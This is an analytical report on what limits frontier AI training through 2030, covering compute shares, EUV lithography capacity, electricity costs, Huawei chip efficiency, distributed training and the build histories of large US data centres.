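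The report's growth rates are hard to reconcile over five years, because installed computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in total, while the largest run grows 1,000-fold. A frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way, so by 2030 it would need about 39%. If runs last three times as long, it would need 13%. If installed compute triples each year, as it did in 2025, and runs stay the same length, it would need about 10%. The share a developer can get matters as much as how many chips the world makes.

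### How much of the world's compute one run can claim

Epoch AI based its 26% on Google, which appeared to own about a third of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. But not all of a company's chips are available for a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that Google DeepMind, its AI lab, probably used slightly less than half of that. The rest served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

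At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three held about 20 to 30% of the total. Even if they had merged and put every chip into one training run, they would only have reached the share that the 2024 study assigned to a single developer.

The chip ceiling is proportional to this share. If the world had 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and the total grows 2.3-fold each year, it will have about 450 million by the end of 2029. At 40% of rated speed, each can do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

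| Share of world compute in one run | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the share in *AI in 2030* | 11 million | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 6%, half the compute of a developer like OpenAI | 27 million | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 12%, all of that developer's compute | 54 million | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 26%, the 2024 assumption | 117 million | 8 × 10²⁹ |

The chip ceiling is close to Epoch AI's 2024 median of 9 × 10²⁹ with the old share, but ten times lower with the share that runs have actually taken, which puts it below the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI thought feasible.

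Epoch AI also applied the 26% to the power supply, so a smaller share lowers the chip and power ceilings equally and doesn't make chips scarcer than power. Both ceilings move closer to the data ceiling, or further below it, which makes data and latency even less likely to be the first limit.

The leading developers are already raising their shares of world compute by renting chips from others. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. In You's forecast, world compute grows about threefold in 2026, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grows about fourfold.

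### Lithography machines as the cap

Patel expects ASML's EUV tools to become the limit on chip production by 2028 or 2029. These tools use light to print a chip's circuits on a wafer one layer at a time, and each wafer needs many passes. He starts his estimate from the number of wafers needed to make one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for the main processor wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
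| All passes for one gigawatt | the above, plus 6,000 older-process wafers and 170,000 memory wafers | about 2 million |
| Passes one tool makes in a year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | about 590,000 |
| Tools for one gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | about 3.5 |
| Tools in 2030 | 250–300 already installed, plus 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030 | about 700 |
| Ceiling | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW a year |

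Patel's 200 GW is a yearly figure, though he doesn't say so when he gives it. The calculation uses the 2 million passes that 3.5 tools make in a year, and they can make another 2 million the next. He also compares the 200 GW with the gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wants in 2030. After a few years at 200 GW a year, the total in use would be much higher.

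A data centre that costs about $50 billion depends on three and a half ASML lithography tools, which together cost about $1.2 billion. Buyers could therefore pay far more for the tools, but ASML's suppliers take years to expand.

The weakest assumption is that every tool makes AI chips. Patel himself says that phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 20 GW he expects in the United States in 2026 would occupy about 70 tools, very roughly a fifth of the world's fleet. If AI gets half the fleet in 2030, the ceiling is 100 GW a year. If it gets a quarter, the ceiling is 50 GW, and Altman's plan alone would use all of it. Tools delivered during 2030 won't contribute much that year, because ASML takes each one apart for shipping, and rebuilding and testing it takes many months. Without those 100 tools, the ceiling would be about 170 GW even if all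 the others made AI chips.

Patel also leaves out improvements in the tools, which would raise the estimate. If upgrades make the whole fleet 50% faster, half the fleet could support 150 GW a year. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use, and its chief executive said in October that they add "significant wafer capacity" (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026).

ASML's plans already exceed Patel's delivery figures. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring output to 105 to 110 tools in 2028, while Patel's figure of 100 is for 2030. By October ASML expected this to fall short of demand and was considering a larger increase. Some customers already want to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter,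 vows to expand capacity* (2026).

If ASML's output grows by 30% every year to 2030, the fleet reaches about 860 tools and the ceiling about 245 GW a year. ASML would be making nearly three times as many tools a year as in 2026, but the ceiling would be less than a quarter higher than Patel's. Much of the 2030 fleet is already installed or on order, so the share of the fleet that AI gets matters more than how fast ASML expands.

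Even the lower estimates of the ceiling are high compared with the power projections. At fifty gigawatts a year, a single year would add as much as EPRI and Epoch AI thought all AI in the United States might use by 2030. Two hundred gigawatts is about a sixth of total US generating capacity. EUV tools can therefore be the first limit only if electricity for AI grows much faster than the 2025 forecast. Patel thinks it will, so his disagreement with Epoch AI is mainly about power.

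EUV tools would also limit the world's total compute long before they limited a single training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days would take roughly 11 GW of Rubin chips. Making those chips would occupy about 40 tools for a year, or 5 to 6% of the 2030 fleet.

One way around the EUV limit is to use older factories. Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which needs little or no EUV. NVIDIA's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a chip two generations newer does only about three times as many.

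Patel replied that raw speed understates the gap. Companies run a large model on many chips, and data move within a chip at tens of terabytes a second, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. When each chip has less computing power, more of the data must travel over the slower connections. Running two Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs outperformed the previous generation by about 20 times, although their raw speed was only two or three times higher. He still thinks companies might use the older factories if compute becomes valuable enough, though they would need more chips and more electricity.

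## Cost models: trading chips against electricity

Chips from older factories are a bad choice for a company short of power, but they may be a good one for a company that has power and can't buy modern chips, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute.

### What a year of electricity costs

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At $50 per MWh, a little below the price that Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model implies, that electricity costs $0.44 billion. Hardware and buildings for the same gigawatt cost $35 to 50 billion, or $7 to 10 billion a year if written off evenly over five years.

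| Price per MWh | Yearly bill for 1 GW | Share of total cost if capital costs $7 billion a year | Share if capital costs $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | 6% | 4% |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | 11% | 8% |
| $200 | $1.75 billion | 20% | 15% |
| $285 | $2.50 billion | 26% | 20% |

Electricity reaches a fifth of total cost at $200 to $285 per MWh, four to nearly six times the starting price. At that point, the electricity bill equals a quarter of the capital cost.

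The capital figures are for a gigawatt of servers. Cooling and electrical losses add about 14% to the power used, which lowers the range to $175 to $250. Five years is also too short a life for the buildings. If the owner spreads Epoch AI's $14 billion of non-computing costs over fifteen years and the $30 billion of hardware over five, capital costs $6.9 billion a year, about the bottom of the range. Interest would raise that cost.

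A study described by the business school HEC Paris allows a rough check on the price. It counts 113 GW of planned US data-centre capacity by 2035, and in its scenario for that year data centres pay about $85 billion for electricity. If that bill covers roughly those projects, electricity costs about $0.75 billion per gigawatt that year, or 7 to 10% of total cost.

Once a company has bought its chips, it can afford to pay far more for electricity. Suppose it has $30 billion of hardware in a warehouse without power. The hardware loses $6 billion in value each year whether or not it runs. If a year of its compute would sell for only $6 billion, running it is still worthwhile at any electricity price below about $685 per MWh.

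### Price or waiting time

Epoch AI has used electricity's small share of total cost to argue against the common view that the United States is running out of power for AI. Anson Ho and three colleagues made this case in December 2025 in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page summarizes the argument by calling power "less of a bottleneck than you think".

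*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026, Epoch AI) argues that an operator who can pay for chips can probably pay for power, because energy costs little next to hardware. US generation has not grown for decades because suppliers have had little reason to expand it, not because they tried and failed. Demand has not grown either, and the price of electricity after inflation has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Gas turbines can provide power quickly, as they did for xAI, and solar can add more, although batteries run down after a few hours.

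The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because power companies build enough plants to meet demand in the few busiest hours. Ostrovsky says that if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid could free up 76 GW. The cut equals about 22 hours a year at full load. On Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers, it would cost the owner about $21 million a year, while waiting a year for a new connection would cost hundreds of times as much. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

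Most critics accept that buyers can afford the electricity, but object that money doesn't bring it any sooner. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) argues that the United States has enough energy but a long queue to connect power plants and data centres to the grid. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Grid operators generally take projects in order of arrival, regardless of their value, and give no credit to those that offer to cover their own needs for short periods. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* puts the wait for new data centres in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. It argues that developers now care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, and that the largest cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own.

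Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but there is also a wait for turbines. *US AI boom faces electric shock* (Bousso, 2026), a Reuters column, cites a consultancy's count of 46 data centres that plan their own power plants, totalling 56 GW. Executives at two of the main turbine makers, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, have said they are sold out for years. The xAI project that Ostrovsky gives as an example took 122 days, but it was a 140 MW site, and 56 GW is 400 times that. One rich buyer can get turbines quickly by outbidding others, but buyers as a group can't get them faster until factories expand.

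The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much higher prices would increase the supply of power over the next few years. Electricity's small share of cost shows that AI companies would pay several times the usual price, but not how much more power they would get for it by 2028.

Over a longer period, total electricity demand matters too. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) starts from Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of a tenfold rise to 50 GW by 2030 and extends the same growth to 2035, reaching 500 GW. Running 500 GW all year would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours, more than the 4,195 the United States consumed in 2025. Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, concludes that AI companies need to invest much more in energy infrastructure now. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably keep up with demand through 2030, when he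 says AI data centres could need 100 GW. Both could be right, because Horton's largest numbers are for the years after 2030.

### Using more electricity when good chips are scarce

Chinese companies face the opposite shortage. US export rules keep them from buying NVIDIA's best chips, but electricity is plentiful. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given".

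Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 suits those conditions. It links 384 of the company's Ascend processors with optical cables so that they work as one machine. Tom's Hardware puts its speed at roughly 300 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second) and its power use at nearly four times that of comparable NVIDIA systems. The nearest equivalent, NVIDIA's NVL72 rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, runs at 180 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit rating of 360 PFLOPS. The 16-bit speed is the right comparison because Huawei's figure works out at 0.78 PFLOPS per processor, which matches the 16-bit speed of the Ascend 910C.

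| | NVIDIA NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 |
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 180 PFLOPS | about 300 PFLOPS |
| Speed per processor | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS |
| Power | 132 kW | about 520 kW |
| Speed per kilowatt | 1.4 PFLOPS | 0.6 PFLOPS |

Huawei's system provides about 1.7 times as much compute as NVIDIA's, but uses five times as many processors and four times the power. It therefore uses a little under 2.4 times as much electricity for the same compute.

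Matching one NVL72 with Huawei's equipment would take about 180 kW more power, which costs about $79,000 a year at $50 per MWh. The NVL72 costs about $3 million, or $600,000 a year over five years. The extra electricity adds about 13% to that yearly cost, which would not deter a buyer who can't get an NVL72. The extra power would matter more to a company with a fixed 100 MW and a choice of suppliers, since it would get less than half as much compute if it chose Huawei.

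The figures for a working site are similar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and that its computing equipment draws 170 MW. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, the size of the cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. The site does about 0.94 PFLOPS per kilowatt in 8-bit arithmetic. An NVL72 does about 2.5, after a 10% allowance for other computing equipment, so Horinger uses about 2.6 times as much power for the same work. Some of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Bs, which are older than the 910C.

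With NVL72 racks, the same compute would need about 65 MW, 105 MW less than the site uses. At $50 per MWh, the extra electricity costs about $46 million a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years, so the extra electricity adds less than 4% to the yearly cost.

The price of Huawei's chips can't be inferred from Epoch AI's $6.4 billion estimate, because Epoch AI seems to have multiplied the power by a standard cost per watt. Its estimate comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt at every stage of the build. If Huawei's chips do cost that much, the buyer pays about as much per gigawatt as an American company and gets less than half the compute. Most of the extra cost of using weaker chips would then come from the hardware.

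Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028. The last building, which will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, makes up 37,000 of those H100-equivalents and 135 MW of the power. If so, it would do over 40% less 8-bit work per megawatt than the earlier buildings. This comparison uses peak 8-bit speed, which doesn't account for memory, so the new chips may be better for real work than it suggests. Still, Huawei doesn't seem to be trying hard to save electricity.

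More power can make up for worse chips, but not for a shortage of them. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. NVIDIA had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But NVIDIA's compute per gigabyte of memory would rise over the same period from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of NVIDIA's.

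China may soon test this trade-off on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wants Huawei chips for a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide as much computing power as about 470,000 H100s, compared with 1.25 million for a gigawatt of NVL72s. The Next Web says Huawei couldn't supply an order that large from stock.

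The hardware comparison also leaves out software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring to train on Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost.

### Running chips below full power

A company short of power wants the most work from each watt. In CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, Cope argues that peak speed then matters less than how much work a system can sustain without wasting power while it waits for memory or networks.

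Slowing the chips down cuts a site's power use by less than the 30% per card that Apartsin and Aperstein measured, because GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

Suppose a site running at full speed uses 1.00 unit of electricity per answer, 0.40 for the GPU and 0.60 for everything else. At Apartsin and Aperstein's most efficient setting, the GPU uses 0.7 times as much energy per answer, or 0.28 units, but each answer takes about 1.2 times as long. If the other equipment draws the same power as before, it uses 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72 units. The total is still 1.00, so the site saves no electricity.

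Some of the other equipment, especially cooling, would draw less power when the GPUs do. If half of that 0.60 falls in proportion to GPU power, the total comes to 0.85. A site with a fixed power supply could then produce about 18% more, but it would need 41% more GPUs. For a gigawatt site with $30 billion of hardware, those GPUs would cost about $12 billion, while enlarging the whole site by 18% would cost about $8 billion if the power were available. Slowing chips this much makes sense only for an operator who can't get more power. A milder limit would probably work better, because the other equipment would waste less energy while the GPUs finish their work.

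### When to replace old chips

Replacing old chips also raises compute per watt, and it costs more. Take a site with one gigawatt of power and no prospect of more. Call the yearly revenue from a gigawatt of new chips R and the yearly cost of buying them c. The new chips do k times as much work per watt as the old ones, so the old ones earn R ÷ k. The electricity and building cost the same either way and cancel out. Replacement pays when

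R − c > R ÷ k, which means k > R ÷ (R − c)

Spreading $30 billion of hardware over five years makes c $6 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, and we can use that rate to convert k into a hardware age.

| Yearly revenue from 1 GW of new chips | Replace when new chips do this much more per watt | Age of the old chips |
|---|---|---|
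| $7 billion | 7 times | 5.8 years |
| $8.5 billion | 3.4 times | 3.6 years |
| $12 billion | 2 times | 2.1 years |
| $18 billion | 1.5 times | 1.2 years |

The second row uses Epoch AI's full yearly cost for a gigawatt of servers, which is roughly what that compute should sell for when no input is scarce. If a power shortage raises the price of compute, scrapping chips sooner becomes more profitable.

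Without the power limit, the company could put the new chips on another site and keep the old ones running as long as they earn more than their electricity costs. With $8.5 billion in revenue and about $0.5 billion in electricity costs, they would do so until new chips are 17 times as efficient, which takes about eight and a half years. The fixed power supply cuts a chip's working life by more than half.

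These replacement ages are sensitive to the assumptions. Energy efficiency improved by only 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate the 3.6 years becomes five. A hall designed for older chips may also need new cooling, and a refit that adds $1 billion a year would raise the replacement threshold from 3.4 to 5.7 times. Selling the old chips for the equivalent of $1 billion a year would instead lower it from 3.4 to 2.4 times, which is reached after about two and a half years. The buyers would be companies with spare power and too few chips.

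### Fibre in place of a large local power supply

Power is also a local constraint. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky, while a leading training run could need 10 GW by 2030. A developer could instead train one model across several smaller data centres, placed where the grid has spare power.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW training network with data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 MW of capacity that it rarely uses. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most spare capacity, generates about 2% of what it could in a year. The network could power about 51,000 NVL72 racks and complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. A 4,800 km fibre-optic ring would connect the sites.

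Every site keeps a full copy of the model. For each batch of training data, each site processes its share and computes a gradient, the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's errors. The sites then pass their gradients around the ring and add them up, so every copy gets the same update before the next batch begins.

Epoch AI considers a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million batches, at 4.8 seconds each. It allows a quarter of a second per batch for exchanging gradients, so that the run takes at most 5% longer. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. The gradients come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, which take about 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The whole exchange takes about 0.22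 seconds, which is within that allowance.

Epoch AI puts the network at $410 million, about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for the switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks $150 billion. If the owner writes those off over five years, they cost $48 billion a year, so the network costs about as much as three days of the cluster. The five extra days of training add about $0.7 billion. Waiting a year for 10 GW in one place would cost far more.

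The largest technical doubt is batch size. Epoch AI estimated a batch of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating a rule that the useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the data. The largest batch for DeepSeek's V3 model was 63 million tokens. If that were the limit, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange of gradients could make the run about 80% longer. Faster links would shorten the exchange, but the light's travel time alone is 24 milliseconds, or 9% of 0.27 seconds, so Epoch AI's 5% target would be out of reach at any bandwidth. Engineers can avoid part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others.

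Tests of training across sites have also been much smaller so far than Epoch AI's design. In May 2025 NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's design has 23 sites and about 200 times as many parameters, and a fault at any site or on any link could interrupt the run. A developer would also need permits in many states. A future training method that needs much more communication between chips might work only on a single campus. For these reasons Epoch AI expects companies to first build the largest single sites they can, and to split runs across many sites mainly above 10 GW.

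Fibre links don't add generating capacity either, so the design relies on existing plants that stand idle for most of the year because they are kept for the grid's busiest days. Epoch AI doesn't expect these plants to supply that much power in practice. A site could use less power on the busiest days, since its share of each training batch is proportional to its number of working chips. It would still need a connection, and Epoch AI notes that US grid operators take over 55 months to process requests above 200 MW, which every site in the design exceeds. Splitting the run therefore shortens the wait for power only if the developer can connect directly to the plants, or if grid operators move faster for customers who agree to cut their use on those days.

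Epoch AI's example covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, because pretraining is the hardest work to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, a site can generate attempts or text for a long time without exchanging anything with the others. Training therefore becomes easier to spread out as a developer devotes more of its compute to these two kinds of work.

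## Paying for speed: what finished data centres show

Splitting a training run across many sites is still mostly a plan. Companies in a hurry have so far spent extra on single sites, several of which are now running. Their dates and costs give some idea of how much time extra spending saves. Most of the detail comes from Epoch AI's estimates, based on satellite images and permits, and from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis.

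| Site | Work under way by | First computing | Size | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 | May 2024 | September 2024 | about 300 MW, whole site | grid and rented gas generators |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | March 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW of servers | gas plant across the state line |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW of servers | mainly grid |
| Meta, Prometheus | June 2025 | October 2025 | 676 MW of servers | utility and on-site gas, no backup generators |
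| OpenAI and Oracle, Shackelford County | August 2025 | January 2027 (forecast) | 1.4 GW of servers planned | on-site gas engines only |

Epoch AI estimated most of the dates when computing began. For the largest sites, it expects its estimates to be within three months of the actual date about 80% of the time.

### Colossus and its rented generators

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in Memphis in 122 days, according to Fortune (2024). That count would have begun in early May, but Fortune says xAI chose the site only in June, so the 122 days may include time before the company had a building.

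xAI saved time by constructing very little. It moved into a former Electrolux factory and installed the GPUs in 19 days, as Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, approved a supply of more than 100 MW, but at the rate of Meta's Llama run 100,000 H100s need about 170 MW.

xAI made up the difference with rented generators, so it did not have to wait for a slot in a manufacturer's production queue. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes 16 MW gas turbines that travel by truck, which xAI rented from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid.

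SemiAnalysis has since described the site built in 122 days as 300 MW, but it reached that size only after later expansion. Epoch AI dates the second 100,000 GPUs to February 2025, so doubling the cluster took longer than building the first half.

xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale. It bought a Memphis warehouse on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August it had about 200 MW of cooling in place, enough for 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They say that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much. Cooling is not computing, though. Epoch AI first counts that many GPUs as working in mid-October, seven and a half months after the purchase.

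The power plant for Colossus 2 stands in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border from Memphis, on the site of an old Duke Energy power station. Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

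### Abilene, Meta's tents and Shackelford County

The Abilene campus in Texas is a more conventional build. Its developer, Crusoe, began construction in 2024 and aimed for 1.2 GW by 2026. Epoch AI puts the site at 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 510,000 in May 2026 and just over a million now, with 824 MW of servers. Adding Epoch AI's usual 40% for cooling and losses at such sites gives about 1.15 GW, so Crusoe roughly met its target. Abilene took about twice as long as Colossus 2 to start computing, but it has since grown steadily on mostly grid power.

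Meta tried to save construction time with tent-type data centres, which house servers under a light structure instead of in a conventional hall. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) discusses them. Public estimates cover whole campuses, so nobody outside Meta can say how many months the tents saved. The Prometheus campus in Ohio grew quickly. Epoch AI found no working compute there on 20 September 2025 and about 410,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026. Growth then slowed. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected a million by October, but its latest figure is 770,000.

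According to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), Prometheus also has no backup generators, and many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99% uptime. For extra power in Ohio, Meta turned to the pipeline company Williams, whose plant there uses five types of turbine and engine. Pandey and colleagues infer that Meta took whatever it could get on time.

OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, is the largest of these gas-powered projects, but it isn't finished. More than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each will supply over 2.1 GW, about 50% more than the site's 1.4 GW of servers will draw. Because the site will have no grid connection, the surplus has to cover cooling and engines that are out for repair.

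In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected the site to start up imminently. In June, Epoch AI had forecast that it would reach 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027, at least 17 months after work began. On that forecast, the first building will take at least as long as Abilene's did. The gas engines help because a new project on this scale can no longer count on the kind of grid supply Abilene had. Pandey and colleagues say that data centres in Texas request tens of gigawatts each month, but barely more than one gigawatt was approved in the whole previous year.

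### What an earlier start is worth

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of servers, which adds about 11% to Epoch AI's $44 billion for building and equipping the site. Adding the $5 billion to Epoch AI's $14 billion of non-computing costs gives $19 billion. That is close to what developers charge, since Holbrook and colleagues say a data centre with its own power commonly costs more than $20 billion per gigawatt, before chips.

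A company that pays this premium gets its compute earlier. The number of months it has to gain to break even is

12 × premium ÷ yearly value of a working gigawatt

Estimates of that yearly value differ by a factor of ten. Pandey and colleagues used $10–12 billion, the revenue of a company that rents out AI chips. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that large blocks of compute available within a few months sell for $30–50 billion, and that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion by selling access to their models.

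The answer also depends on whether the company already has its chips. If it does, a delay costs it nearly all the revenue it would have earned in that time. If it can order the chips to arrive when the power does, it loses that revenue but avoids the cost of owning and running the servers, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Yearly value of 1 GW of servers | Earlier start needed if the chips are already bought | Earlier start needed if the chips can wait |
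|---|---|---|
| $10–12 billion | 5–6 months | 17–40 months |
| $30–50 billion | 1.2–2 months | 1.4–2.8 months |
| $100 billion | 18 days | 20 days |

A grid connection can take years, so on-site power is worth its cost in almost every case. The exception is a company at the bottom of the range, with $10 billion of revenue and no chips yet, which would have to save more than three years to break even. Higher running costs slightly increase the time a company must save. If on-site electricity costs $50 per MWh more than grid power, that adds about $0.5 billion a year and raises the time needed from 17 months to 20.

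The $5 billion probably overstates the premium, because it doesn't subtract what a grid connection would cost. An off-grid site may also need no separate backup generators, which would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt. When the grid connection arrives, the owner can keep the plant as backup or sell it.

The $100 billion figure deserves the most caution. SemiAnalysis simulated how many tokens a cluster of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs could produce for coding customers, then multiplied by the prices AI companies charge. That assumes paying customers use the whole cluster, whereas OpenAI uses about half its compute for research and development. Prices would also probably fall if every company added gigawatts at once. The $30–50 billion figure is closer to what buyers pay, but SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation on 90 days' notice, so it is weak evidence of prices two years from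 now.

Meta's decision to leave out backup generators offers a rough check on estimates of a data centre's revenue. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think a backup fleet improves uptime by about one "nine". Going from 99% to 99.9% adds about 79 working hours a year. If the site earns $12 billion a year, those hours are worth $108 million, and a $1 billion fleet takes about nine years to pay for itself. At $100 billion a year, it takes about 13 months. Leaving out the generators therefore makes much more sense at the lower figure. However, the higher figure was calculated for OpenAI and Anthropic, and installing generators might have delayed Meta's site.

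Even at $12 billion a year, developers have good reason to accept equipment a utility would reject. Cleanview, which uses the same $10–12 billion estimate, found that one developer, unable to get enough conventional turbines, placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Holbrook and colleagues describe a buyer who paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, to take over someone else's place in a turbine maker's queue. Turbines bought this way arrive within a couple of years, while a new order might take five.

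### The records, and the gap between them

Since mid-2024 the record for server power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Over a year, that is 2.3 times the power and 3.3 times the compute. Compute per watt at the record sites therefore grew about 40% a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of yearly efficiency gains in AI hardware. With no growth in power, new chips alone would have doubled the compute record about every two years.

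The size of this gap is uncertain. When Epoch AI added random errors to the data to test its compute trend, the estimated growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The lowest equals the growth rate for power.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of servers and about 818,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Abilene, another of the largest sites, has a fifth less power but a quarter more compute, because New Carlisle runs Amazon's own Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Abilene's.

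Chips become more efficient whether or not power is scarce, so the gap does not show which input was limiting growth. The power record is more useful, because it would have levelled off if money could not bring more electricity to a single site. Instead, it has kept more than doubling each year. This is evidence only about the best-funded sites, and a country can run short of power while its largest site keeps growing.

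Colossus 2 now holds the compute record with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times what Colossus 1 had in September 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no other site to meaningfully exceed it until the second half of 2027, when much larger campuses are due.

The ranking by power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, behind New Carlisle, and Epoch AI has since raised the estimate to 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's estimates of server power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a revision of that size is unsurprising.

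### Where extra money bought little time

Developers can't simply pay for a faster air permit. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year needs a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a fairly clean plant reaches that threshold for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, an eighth of what the Shackelford County site needs. Developers respond by moving to states with easier rules, as xAI did, or by choosing fuel cells, which emit much less. Pandey and colleagues say that even quick states can take a year or more to decide.

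Gas also has to reach the site. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for the power stations that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus needs 19 months from federal filing to first use. In Texas, developers increasingly build their own pipelines and deal with a single state regulator. Oracle's New Mexico project still had no approved pipeline route when it missed its August 2026 date for receiving gas.

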